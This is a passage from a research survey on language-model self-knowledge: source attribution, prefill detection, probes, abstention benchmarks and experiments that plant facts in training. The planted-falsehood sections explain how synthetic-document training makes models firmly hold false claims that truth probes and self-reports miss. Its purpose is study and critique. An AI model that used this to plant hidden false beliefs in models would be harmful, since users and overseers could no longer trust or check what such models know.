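Familiarity, however, carries information about the particular model. Brzezinka compared two models with versions that had received further pretraining on Polish text. The further training made the models' familiarity scores follow the popularity of Polish names on Wikipedia more closely, raising the rank correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. If the scores reflected only how obscure a name is in general, they would depend less on what the model had read. This partly answers the objection that a probe detects only easy questions, although exposure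 to a name doesn't show that a model knows the facts about it.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, argues that a model can judge what it knows without introspection. In the Haiku example, the mechanism that recognized a name appeared to be separate from those that retrieved facts about it. Lindsey requires four things before counting a self-report as introspective:

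1. The report is accurate.
2. It depends causally on the internal state it describes.
3. That dependence is internal, so the model isn't just drawing conclusions from its own earlier output.
4. The model represents the state as a state of its own before reporting it.

The Karpathy answer fails the first requirement if we read it as an implicit claim to know one of his papers. It may also fail the second. If someone could erase every paper title from the weights while leaving Karpathy's name familiar, the "known answer" features would presumably still respond to the name, and the model would still answer.

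The attention results show that in Gemma 2, the features that mark a name as known also change how strongly the model retrieves facts. This complicates the idea that recognition and retrieval are separate mechanisms. But the influence runs from recognition to retrieval. For the model to judge whether it has the fact, the result of retrieval would have to influence the decision to answer.

The features also have some effect on what the model reports about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given name. Its answers were unreliable even before any intervention, since it leaned towards "yes" for unknown names too. Raising the unknown-name feature made "yes" less likely for known names, and raising the known-name feature made it slightly more likely for unknown ones.

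For unknown names, it matters little in practice whether the familiarity signal counts as introspection. A user who asks about the botanist needs the model to decline, and the signal makes it decline. The signal is also more useful than a probe's reading, because the model already acts on it. But it doesn't prevent false answers about well-known subjects, where familiarity encourages the model to answer. If a model had learned that Curie was born in Kraków, her famous name would suppress a refusal just as it would if the model had learned the truth.

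Catching such errors would require a signal about the particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in the older Gemma 2B, using only questions the model had attempted. They found a feature that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 and was also active on phrases such as "his condition was not disclosed". Since the right and wrong answers concerned different names, familiarity with the names might explain part of this separation. A better test would compare questions about the same person, one the model can answer and one it can't, so that the name is equally familiar in both.

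## Experiments that separate memory from the prompt

The features that mark a name as known would presumably respond to Marie Curie's name whether or not the user had pasted in a short biography of her, so they can't show whether the model took her birthplace from the biography or from its weights. P(IK) can't show this either, because it rises when the prompt contains a relevant document. To find out where an answer comes from, researchers need experiments that control the possible sources. The simplest ones test whether a model can tell its own words from the user's, and involve no facts.

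### Remembering who supplied a word

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a reality-monitoring test designed for people to six open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 families. In half of the trials, a model received two related words and had to repeat the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to supply a second. It then judged whether the second word was external (from the user) or internal (its own), and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

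When the question came straight after each pair, the models identified all of their own words correctly. They made more mistakes about the user's words, mostly when they had failed to copy the word. In one version of the test, Gemma 3 12B gave a wrong word in 63% of the trials that only required copying. When a model has replaced the user's word with another, there is some reason to count the new word as the model's own.

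In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about them. In some conversations, they received feedback after each answer. The table shows how often they identified the source correctly.

| Condition | Model's own words | User's words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |
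| Both combined | 47.6% | 66.4% | 57.0% |

Much of what Ranjan and colleagues describe as an advantage for external words is probably a bias towards answering "external". People who take tests with similar word pairs also tend to mistake words they imagined for words they saw. A model that ignored the evidence and chose "external" 70% of the time would get 70% of the user's words right and 30% of its own. The measure d′ corrects for such a bias. It would be 0 for this model, and a d′ of 2 corresponds to 84% accuracy on both kinds of word when there is no bias. Without feedback, most of the models had a d′ near 0, so they were close to guessing. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which reached 2.0 with 10 pairs and 1.6 with 20, so it could usually tell its own words from the user's.

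With 10 pairs, feedback raised Llama 3.3's d′ to 2.28 but lowered Gemma 3 12B's to −0.95, which means that Gemma systematically gave the opposite of the right answer.

Confidence stopped tracking accuracy after the delay. Within the same conversation, average confidence differed by only 0.001 points between right and wrong judgements. Llama 3.3's judgements were best with feedback and 10 pairs, but in that condition it tended to be more confident when it was wrong, and its confidence separated right judgements from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.34.

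The delay in this experiment is quite different from a delay for a person, because the conversation stays in the prompt. A model could in principle check whether the word appeared in one of the user's messages, but most of these models seem to have failed to do so. Some word pairs may also have been missing, because the researchers left the maximum prompt length at their software's default, and a model would have lost part of any conversation that exceeded it.

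### Words inserted into a model's reply

Developers can often write the start of a model's reply, or a whole earlier reply, and let the model continue from there. This inserted text is called a prefill. It appears in the assistant's turn, so the chat format marks it as the model's own.

Lindsey used prefills to study how Claude models judge whether they meant to say something. He asked a model to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, then replaced its reply with a random word such as "bread". When asked "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", the models usually answered that it was an accident. They could have reread the conversation and judged that "bread" was an unlikely reply, as any outside reader could. They could also have compared the word with their own hidden states from before the reply, which contain information about what they were going to say.

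To distinguish between these explanations, Lindsey added a direction representing "bread" to Claude Opus 4.1's hidden states at the sentence before the inserted reply. The model then disowned the word significantly less often, and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Neither adding an unrelated word's direction nor adding the "bread" direction after the reply had the same effect.

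This is good evidence that the model's answer depends on earlier hidden states as well as the visible text. It is weaker evidence that those states record what the model intended. The change could also have made the sentence seem related to bread, making "bread" look like a natural response. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence, but it might do so even with a distorted representation of the sentence's meaning. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Lindsey stresses that introspection in these models fails more often than it succeeds.

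Models also process their own text differently from other models' text, even when nobody asks them about it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five assistants answer the same 20 prompts, then had each one read all the answers. At every token, they measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when the model is confident about what comes next. Each model's average entropy was lowest on its own answers. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion weights and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no difference, so the effect seems to come from post-training.

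A model can have low entropy on a text without representing that text as its own. A model's answer consists mostly of words it considered likely, and G. and Lindsey found that a less surprising token leads to a more confident prediction of the next one. This could account for at least part of the drop in entropy. They also found that models can report a prefill when asked, but through a different mechanism. The drop is therefore weak evidence that a model can say which text it wrote.

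In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how often newer models notice inserted text. They asked harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and kept the ones it answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted an argument for the opposite preference and asked the model whether the earlier text was its own. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on whether they were in its reasoning, at the start of its answer or in an earlier turn. It never flagged text it had written itself, so its average accuracy over altered and unaltered text was 55% to 68%, where guessing gives 50%. With the most effective prompting the researchers tried, it flagged 95% of the insertions into its reasoning.

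A model can also reject an inserted opinion without reporting that someone inserted it. Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position in 49% of the cases with altered reasoning. In 32% to 40% of all trials, depending on the type of insertion, it either flagged the text but kept the inserted position, or dropped the position without flagging the text. An unfamiliar style mainly made models more likely to flag the text, while a conflict with their preferences mainly made them more likely to return to their usual answer.

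Models rely on some cues that have little to do with authorship. In one test on longer transcripts, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a clue, and removing them changed the results substantially. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a programming transcript as their own if the work had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the programming transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. These models seem to infer authorship from the features of a text, much as people infer the source of a memory from its contents.

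### When the prompt contradicts memory

A model that recognized all of its own words might still be unable to tell whether a fact came from its weights or from a document. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) studied this by making the two sources disagree:

1. Ask the model to complete a statement such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of". Its answer, say "the USA", counts as parametric knowledge, whether or not it is true.
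2. Choose another answer of the same kind that the model considers very unlikely, such as "Japan".
3. Give the model a prompt that states "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan" and then repeats the incomplete statement.
4. Label the case "context" if the model answers "Japan" and "memory" if it answers "the USA". Discard any other answer.
5. Train linear probes to predict this label from the numbers that the model computes within each layer.

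The researchers grouped the statements by type, such as geography, religion or products, and tested each probe on a group left out of its training. Chance was 50%. The best result, 87%, came from the 15th layer of Pythia-1.4B, at the last word before the answer. As a control, they trained probes at the first token of the prompt, which comes before the contradiction. These probes did no better than chance in any of the four models.

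The models relied on memory more often for names that are common in training text, so a probe could have predicted an answer's source by detecting a familiar name. The control makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the first token is often only part of a name.

The probes did best at the last word before the answer, where the model has nearly finished computing its output. Because the researchers used that output to label each case, a probe there could succeed by detecting which answer was coming, without finding a separate signal for its source. However, probes at the false word itself, such as "Japan", also did better than chance, so some information was available earlier. Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge that their correlational results don't explain how the model chooses.

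A conflict between the prompt and the model's memory also makes the source of an answer easy to identify without a probe. If a model has always given "Warsaw" as Curie's birthplace and a user's sketch says Kraków, anyone who knows the earlier answers and the sketch can tell from the model's next answer which source it followed.

### When memory and the document agree

Suppose the pasted sketch is accurate and the model answers "Warsaw". It may have read the answer in the sketch, recalled it or done both, and the output is the same in every case. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for a difference inside the model. They reasoned that a document should change a model's hidden states in a different way if the model already saw it during training. Their method compares two runs:

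1. Give the model a passage from Wikipedia and ask it to continue the text. Save the hidden state at the last token of the prompt in a selection of layers, usually between 10 and 20.
2. Do the same without the passage.
3. In each layer, subtract the second hidden state from the first, then measure how far the difference extends along a fixed direction v, the one along which such differences vary most.
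4. Train a classifier on these measurements, one per layer, to predict whether the passage was in the training data.

For each layer, the measurement is (h₁ − h₀) · v, where h₁ and h₀ are the hidden states with and without the passage. A truth probe's score comes from the same kind of calculation.

Across nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the classifier distinguished passages the model had been trained on from new ones with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95. Baselines that used only the probability the model assigned to the passage's words reached 0.55 to 0.60.

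The labels are doubtful, however. The passages labeled as trained-on came from Wikipedia before March 2017, and the "new" ones from after February 2018. All nine models came out in 2024, so their developers could easily have trained them on the later articles too. The classifier may have learned to separate older text from newer text, just as a probe for errors can succeed by detecting recent dates. Yu and colleagues matched the passages by topic, which changed the AUROC by at most 0.06 in three models. But the matched "new" passages still came from the later period, so this control doesn't address the problem.

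The method also did well on book excerpts, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97, but it fell to chance (0.49 to 0.55) on the MIMIR benchmark. Yu and colleagues attribute this failure to MIMIR, saying that the texts the model trained on and the new texts come from different collections. This is hard to accept because a difference between collections should make the two groups easier to separate. The failure would make more sense if MIMIR's groups lacked some difference, such as date, that the classifier had relied on elsewhere.

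Much of the information is available without comparing two runs. A probe on the model's hidden state for the passage alone had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the full method, and it did better than the full method on both Llama models. Comparing the runs therefore accounts for less than a third of the full method's lead over the probability baselines.

Even perfect detection of trained-on passages would not reveal whether an answer came from memory or the prompt, and Yu and colleagues state that their method can't certify this for any single output. A model may take its answer from the prompt even if it saw the same passage in training, and it may recall a fact from training while reading a passage it has never seen. For example, a biographical sketch of Marie Curie written last week would count as new, but most models could answer that she was born in Warsaw without it.

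Yu and colleagues also added noise to selected groups of layers, which lowered the classifier's AUROC by 0.02 to 0.41. This shows that the classifier depends on those layers. They describe the result as causal evidence, but because they measured the classifier's performance, it doesn't show whether the model's answers depend on the same information.

A cleaner experiment would compare two copies of the same model, only one of which had learned the fact. Researchers can create such copies by inserting facts through further training. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, went further and tried to remove memory as a source. They replaced most names in the pretraining text with placeholders such as "PERSON184", and did the same to the questions and documents they later gave the models. Without a document, these small models answered factual questions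 at close to chance, so the correct answers they gave with one probably came from the prompt. With Wikipedia passages from a search, a model with 1.7 billion weights answered 44.9% of one set of questions correctly, compared with 35.7% for an ordinary model of the same size and training. Such a model has few memories to confuse with the prompt, so it has little need to tell the two apart.

### How a model chooses between the two

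A model could have a signal about its sources and still not use it. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested whether models use such a signal by changing how authoritative a false claim sounded. For example, they told the model either that the grass is definitely purple or that this was an unverified rumour. They then asked it for the colour of the grass and compared its scores for 12 colours. Qwen2.5-7B gave the prompt's colour in 90% of cases when the claim sounded authoritative and in 14% when it was presented as a rumour.

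The researchers next looked for a direction in the hidden states that represents authority. They used prompts in which the claim was true and was either stated with authority ("definitely green") or reported as a rumour, and subtracted the average hidden state for rumours from the average for authoritative claims. Since the claim agreed with memory in all of these prompts, the direction could not simply encode a conflict between them. Adding three or four times this difference to the hidden states raised the share of rumours that the model followed from 14% to 76%, and subtracting it lowered the share of authoritative claims that the model followed from 90% to 6%.

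But a strong push can have effects that ordinary variation in the hidden state doesn't. Shih and colleagues therefore swapped natural values between matching prompts. If s is the authority direction, scaled to length 1, and z is how far a hidden state extends along it, the edited state for a rumour is

h′ = h(rumour) + [z(authoritative) − z(rumour)] s.

Researchers gave the rumour prompt the authority value of its counterpart and left the rest of its hidden state unchanged. They also made the opposite swap, and repeated both in eight layers. The swaps closed 68% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. Swaps along random directions had almost no effect.

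These percentages add the effects of the two swaps, so a complete exchange would score 200%. Suppose a model follows 80% of authoritative claims and 20% of rumours, and the swaps change these figures to 60% and 40%. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 20, which scores 67%, although each swap moved the model only a third of the way to the other condition. Shih and colleagues write that the swaps reproduced 30% to 68% of the shift caused by authority, but the average swap reproduced only half as much, about 34% in Qwen and 15% in OLMo.

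The evidence is also much stronger for Qwen than for Llama or OLMo. When the researchers used control directions that matched how real hidden states vary, the authority direction had only 1.2 times the effect of the best control in Llama, and the difference in OLMo was marginal.

A direction learned on one kind of question was much less effective on another. The researchers ran a second experiment in Qwen with questions about what objects are made of. The table shows how much of the gap the swaps closed with each direction. The values always came from the task being tested.

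| Direction learned from | Tested on colours | Tested on materials |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 74% | 9% |
| Materials | 21% | 57% |

The values transferred better than the directions. Inserting authority values from colour prompts along the direction learned from materials closed 68% of the gap. Average values worked at least as well as values from individual prompts, so the transferred values may have carried little more than the difference between high and low authority.

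A second pair of tasks, about states and countries, shows that a signal can be easy to read from a model yet have little effect on its answers. A direction learned on either task separated authoritative claims from rumours on the other almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. But swapping values along that direction changed the share of answers that followed the prompt by at most 0.04, while presenting a claim as authoritative rather than as a rumour changed it by 0.45 to 0.49. The researchers edited only one layer at a time in this test, compared with eight in the others, which may partly explain the weak effect.

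The direction also represents only how credible a claim in the prompt sounds, not where an answer came from. This can help a model decide whether to follow the claim. For example, a model could use it to reject a rumour that Curie was born in Kraków without any record of where its answer, "Warsaw", came from.

None of these studies shows a model that can reliably distinguish "I remember this" from "you told me this". To test for this, researchers would have to control whether a fact was in the weights, the prompt or both, ask the model where its answer came from, and check that its report changed when they changed the source. They would also need questions the model can answer only by guessing. Otherwise, a model could pass by searching the prompt for the answer and reporting a memory whenever it found nothing. Such a model would invent a birthplace for the Belgian botanist and claim to remember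 it.

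## Experiments that plant facts during training

Outsiders can't know whether the Belgian botanist's dictionary entry was in a commercial model's training text, or how many pages repeated the Kraków error. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the facts themselves and training a model on them. They know exactly what the model was shown, how often and when, and they can compare it with a copy that wasn't trained on those facts. They still have to find out what the model learned from them, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether a model believes a planted fact requires much the same methods as checking any other belief.

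### How facts enter the weights

Zucchet and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, such as a birthplace and an employer, and trained models with 44 million weights on their biographies. They knew how common each birthplace, employer and other value was, so they could calculate the best possible loss for a model that had learned these frequencies but nothing about any individual. The models quickly reached that loss and stayed there for a long time before they began to learn facts about individuals. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During the plateau, the models developed the attention patterns that carry information from a name to the answer. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed the plateau, the new model skipped it.

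As soon as the models learned facts about individuals, they also began to hallucinate, giving confident wrong answers about people they had never read about. A model calibrated in the sense of the once-seen-facts bound would instead have based its answers about these people on the overall frequencies. Training put little pressure on these models to do so, because the text repeatedly described the same people and overconfidence about anyone else was never penalized. The models were still less confident about unfamiliar people than about familiar ones, so their confidence carried some information about what they had learned.

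Training a model on new facts can damage its memory of older ones. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a finished model on biographies of new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies reduced the final damage but didn't prevent the initial drop. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) had reported a similar problem in question answering. Models learned new facts more slowly than facts that agreed with their existing knowledge, and their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as they learned the new ones.

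Later work shows that the mix of training questions matters. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B a set of biographies, then trained it to answer four types of question, such as what a person had studied. When every training question of one type concerned people the model had never read about, its accuracy on that type of question fell by more than half for people it did know. The drop was much smaller if the model could answer some of the training questions of that type from memory. If it could answer none, even a small number of questions about unknown people lowered accuracy considerably. A plausible explanation is that the model learns to make up answers to a type of question if it never practises recalling them.

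The two groups disagree about the mechanism. Dang and colleagues found that training on new facts weakened the model's attention to the name in the question, and that adding a little familiar material late in training restored this attention and much of the accuracy. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns stayed stable, and concluded that new facts corrupt the stored associations. Dang's group fine-tuned pretrained models on questions, while Zucchet's trained tiny models on biographies, so each may be right about its own setting.

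### Making a model believe something false

Facts about invented people don't contradict anything a model has learned. Researchers have to plant claims that contradict the truth to find out whether a model treats falsehoods differently from well-founded facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 falsehoods of four kinds in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time.

| Kind of falsehood | Example |
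|---|---|
| Event after the training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Flagrant error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

They compared three ways of planting them:

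1. **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one. This leaves the weights unchanged.
2. **Direct editing.** An algorithm called AlphaEdit changes weights so that a subject leads to a different answer. For example, the best temperature for baking a cake might become 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers broke each false story into many one-sentence edits.
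3. **Synthetic documents.** A language model wrote news articles, academic papers, textbook passages and other texts that treat the falsehood as true. The researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents, about 20 million tokens in total, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They then tested how deep the belief went. They asked the model to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, to see whether it would use the cake falsehood in distant contexts. To test its resistance to correction, they told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the falsehood, and had a second model argue against the falsehood over four turns. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false or the true version. The results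 exclude ambiguous answers.

Direct editing did poorly on nearly everything. Prompting and training on synthetic documents both led models to use the falsehoods in distantly related contexts, but the prompted models often abandoned them when challenged. The models trained on documents mostly kept them, except for some of the flagrant ones, and sometimes tried to convince the challenger. Models trained on paraphrases of a single account did about as well on direct questions as those trained on varied documents, but much worse when they had to apply the falsehood elsewhere.

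Longer reasoning barely helped. The researchers had Qwen3-32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens and urged it to look for contradictions, but it changed its position in at most 10% of cases. In one answer, it noted that 350°F is the common advice but still chose 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training may not teach models to question their own beliefs.

It is hard to say whether these models believe the falsehoods in the ordinary sense. The model trained on the gravity falsehood used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, yet called it an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A model might also be only pretending to believe a falsehood. To test this, the researchers told an unmodified model to pretend that a falsehood was true. It stopped pretending when asked to scrutinize its reasoning, whereas models trained on documents usually kept the falsehood.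 This is good evidence against simple pretence, but it doesn't rule out a more persistent kind of role-play.

### What probes detect in planted falsehoods

Slocum and colleagues first used a standard truth probe, trained on general knowledge and tested on Marks and Tegmark's simple statements. For planted facts, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false, except for the most flagrant errors. The same happened when they planted the falsehood with a prompt, even though prompted models tended to abandon it when challenged. The probe therefore doesn't distinguish a firmly held belief from a claim the model readily abandons.

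They then looked for any direction that could distinguish the planted falsehoods from true facts. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not planted. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a linear probe to separate true from false on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. They call this adversarial probing because the probe learns from known examples of planted falsehoods. The planted true facts serve as a control. Without them, a probe could succeed by detecting any trace that synthetic documents leave, whether or not their content is false.

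These probes identified most of the planted falsehoods. Among those planted with documents, they missed all the ones about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The misses on later events are unsurprising because the model had read nothing to contradict those claims. The misses on earlier events are more informative because the original training text supported the true version. But five facts is a very small sample, and a linear probe trained on 59 topics may miss a signal that the model has.

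A successful probe also does not show that the model disbelieves a claim. Slocum and colleagues found that one of the adversarial probes relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the researchers suspect that the probe relied on this difference.

Falsehoods took hold better when the original model had given them a higher probability before training. That probability explained about 60% of the variation on most of the tests. Conflict with a model's other knowledge therefore seems to be the main obstacle to planting a false belief. The error about Curie would probably be one of the easier falsehoods to plant and one of the harder ones to detect, because Kraków is a plausible birthplace for a Polish scientist.

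### Asking the model what was planted

A model might also be able to report that training had changed its beliefs. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently been trained on false information and asked what it was. Models trained only on synthetic documents sometimes named the planted topic. But they named it about as often when the question described the information as true. They could tell that the topic had become prominent but not that the claim was false.

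The planted topic was prominent because the training was so narrow, and these models also brought it up in loosely related conversations. The researchers reduced this prominence by mixing web pages into the training data and by starting each synthetic document with a fixed tag that they left out of the loss. The models could then hardly ever name the topic, though they still held the false belief.

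Planting a false fact can also make a model worse at telling real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether things such as the invented "Ondari River" were real or fictional. Models trained on synthetic documents about a single false fact did worse than the original model. Findings from planted facts may therefore not fully apply to models with ordinary training.

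In their main experiment, Sutradhar and Roger tried to get models to treat statements in the prompt as their own knowledge. They trained the models on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a statement of its fact in a special field of the prompt. They then put a new falsehood in that field. After training on 4,000 facts, Qwen3-8B acted on new falsehoods without mentioning the prompt in about 76% of its answers to simple questions. In one case, its reasoning included "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995 by Bill Gates", a claim from the prompt.

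A model's claim to remember something is therefore weak evidence of where the information came from, at least after this kind of training. The larger Qwen3.6-27B, however, usually still said that the claim came from the prompt, even after this training. It acted on the falsehoods about 90% of the time, but it did so without mentioning the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

### Traces of when a name was learned

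If a model had some record of when it learned a fact, it might be able to recognize a recent change to its beliefs. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, looked for such a record in Llama-3.2-1B:

1. Divide 16,000 famous people into six groups and replace each name with a random string, so that nothing from pretraining gives the person away.
2. Train the model on questions and answers about each group in turn, with five passes (epochs) through each.
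3. Ask a new kind of question about each string, such as what it stands for, and save the hidden state just before the answer.
4. Average the hidden states for each group and compare the six averages.

When projected onto a suitable plane, the averages lay almost on a straight line in the order of training. Linear probes, tested on individual names they had not been trained on, also separated the first group from the last with more than 90% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Neighbouring groups were harder to separate. As a check, the researchers trained another model on all six groups mixed together from the start, and probes on that model did no better than chance.

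The order also remained detectable after further training. The researchers trained the six-stage model for 30 more epochs on all the groups mixed together, so nothing in the training rewarded keeping them apart. Probe accuracy fell to about 63%, still above chance. With more natural names and more varied sentences, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 60%.

The direction seems mainly to reflect how recently the model last trained on a name. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on an earlier group again, that group moved to the most recent end of the line. But recency can't be the whole explanation, because training on a group for 15 epochs instead of five moved it further in the same direction, and 30 epochs of mixed training should have made all the groups equally recent. The groups also fell in order along a direction that separated names the model had seen from names it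 hadn't, so the signal may be related to the familiarity features that Ferrando and colleagues found. Simple measures of confidence and of the size of the hidden states explained only part of the signal.

To test whether a model could report which training stage a name came from, the researchers took a separate model trained on only two groups and trained it further to answer that question. It was right for 79.8% of the names left out of this extra training. A model can therefore be trained to use this information in its output, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary models use it.

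The signal is also much stronger for names than for particular facts. In another two-stage experiment, every person appeared in both stages but with different questions, such as birth date in one and occupation in the other. Probes identified the stage of a particular question with only about 60% accuracy, and mixed training erased even this signal. So if someone planted a false birthplace for Curie late in training, the timing might do little to distinguish it from older facts about her.

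### Labels of reliability

The reliability of a source is more useful than its date for judging a claim. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model learns more from a source that has proved reliable. They used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights and two random strings as source tags:

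1. Train the model on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each marked with one of the tags, and on questions about the people behind the made-up names. Definitions with the first tag always agree with the answers to the questions, and those with the second never do.
2. Train it on new definitions with both tags, this time without any questions.
3. Ask questions about the new names.

The model answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. It was greater in larger models and when the researchers asked directly whom a name stood for. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so it must have learned to do so in the first stage.

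On the direct question, the model did even better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable source's tag. That looks more like distrust of the unreliable source than trust in the reliable one, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain it.

A source's reliability can apparently affect how much a model learns from it without leaving a readable label on what the model has learned. The researchers trained linear probes on the model's hidden states as it processed a question about a name, to identify which tag had marked that name's definition. The probes failed with the standard definitions, in which the tag came before the name, but succeeded when the name came first. A model can therefore store a source label in some conditions, but the effect on learning doesn't seem to require one.

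Slocum and colleagues found much weaker effects with more realistic documents. Attributing the false claims to well-known experts and institutions, to fictional ones, or to nobody made little difference to how firmly the models believed them. They also opened every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The warning weakened belief only in the flagrant falsehoods. When asked to assess such a document, the models easily recognized it as untrustworthy, but training on it still changed their beliefs.

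The two sets of results are compatible, because the random tags predicted which definitions would help with later questions, whereas nothing in Slocum and colleagues' training gave the model a reason to use the warnings. Models might learn to use real labels, such as the name of an encyclopedia or a gossip site, if these predicted accuracy throughout pretraining. This is a conjecture, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied only artificial data.

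One kind of label did keep falsehoods out of a model's ordinary answers. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began by telling it that certain claims were false and that it should pretend they were true. Without this instruction, the trained model did not treat the claims as true. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its normal behaviour. But the researchers had to identify the falsehoods themselves, which nobody can do for a whole pretraining corpus.

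Models retain some traces of when they encountered a name, and they can learn less from a source that has been unreliable. But these experiments have not found a general signal that marks a fact as well-founded. The adversarial probes come closest, and they work best on claims that conflict with much else the model has learned.

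## Abstention in released models and in training experiments

A model can be useful without a general marker of well-founded facts, as long as it declines most of the questions it would get wrong and answers most of the others. Testers now measure this behavior in released models, and developers train for it.

### Three scores from one test

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of 6,000 hard factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The model has no documents or search tools, and the prompt tells it that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not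 attempted. The test yields three figures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- **Net score** is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it runs from −100 to 100. It corresponds to a penalty of L = 1 for a wrong answer.
- **Hallucination rate** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its accuracy is 60%, its net score is 50 and its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%. The table compares this model with three others. All four would get 70 questions right if they had to answer everything, so they differ only in what they decline.

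| What the model declines | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 40 | 100% |
| 30 questions, 20 of which it would get wrong | 60 | 10 | 30 | 60% | 50 | 25% |
| Half of the questions, at random | 35 | 15 | 50 | 35% | 20 | 23% |
| Everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The model that declines at random has a slightly lower hallucination rate than the one that chooses well, and the model that never answers has a rate of zero. A low hallucination rate alone is therefore not evidence of self-knowledge. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If the 60-10-30 model learned the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, it would make no more errors, but its hallucination rate would double to 50%.

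The net score is harder to inflate, because declining at random lowers it for any model that is right more often than wrong. But on a test this hard, many models get most of their answers wrong and would score higher by never answering.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested had a net score above zero. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8. GPT-5 (high reasoning) and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26%, but its accuracy was 16%, which gives a net score of about −6. Among open-weight models, larger ones tended to be more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

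Scores were far higher by autumn 2026. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%), and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

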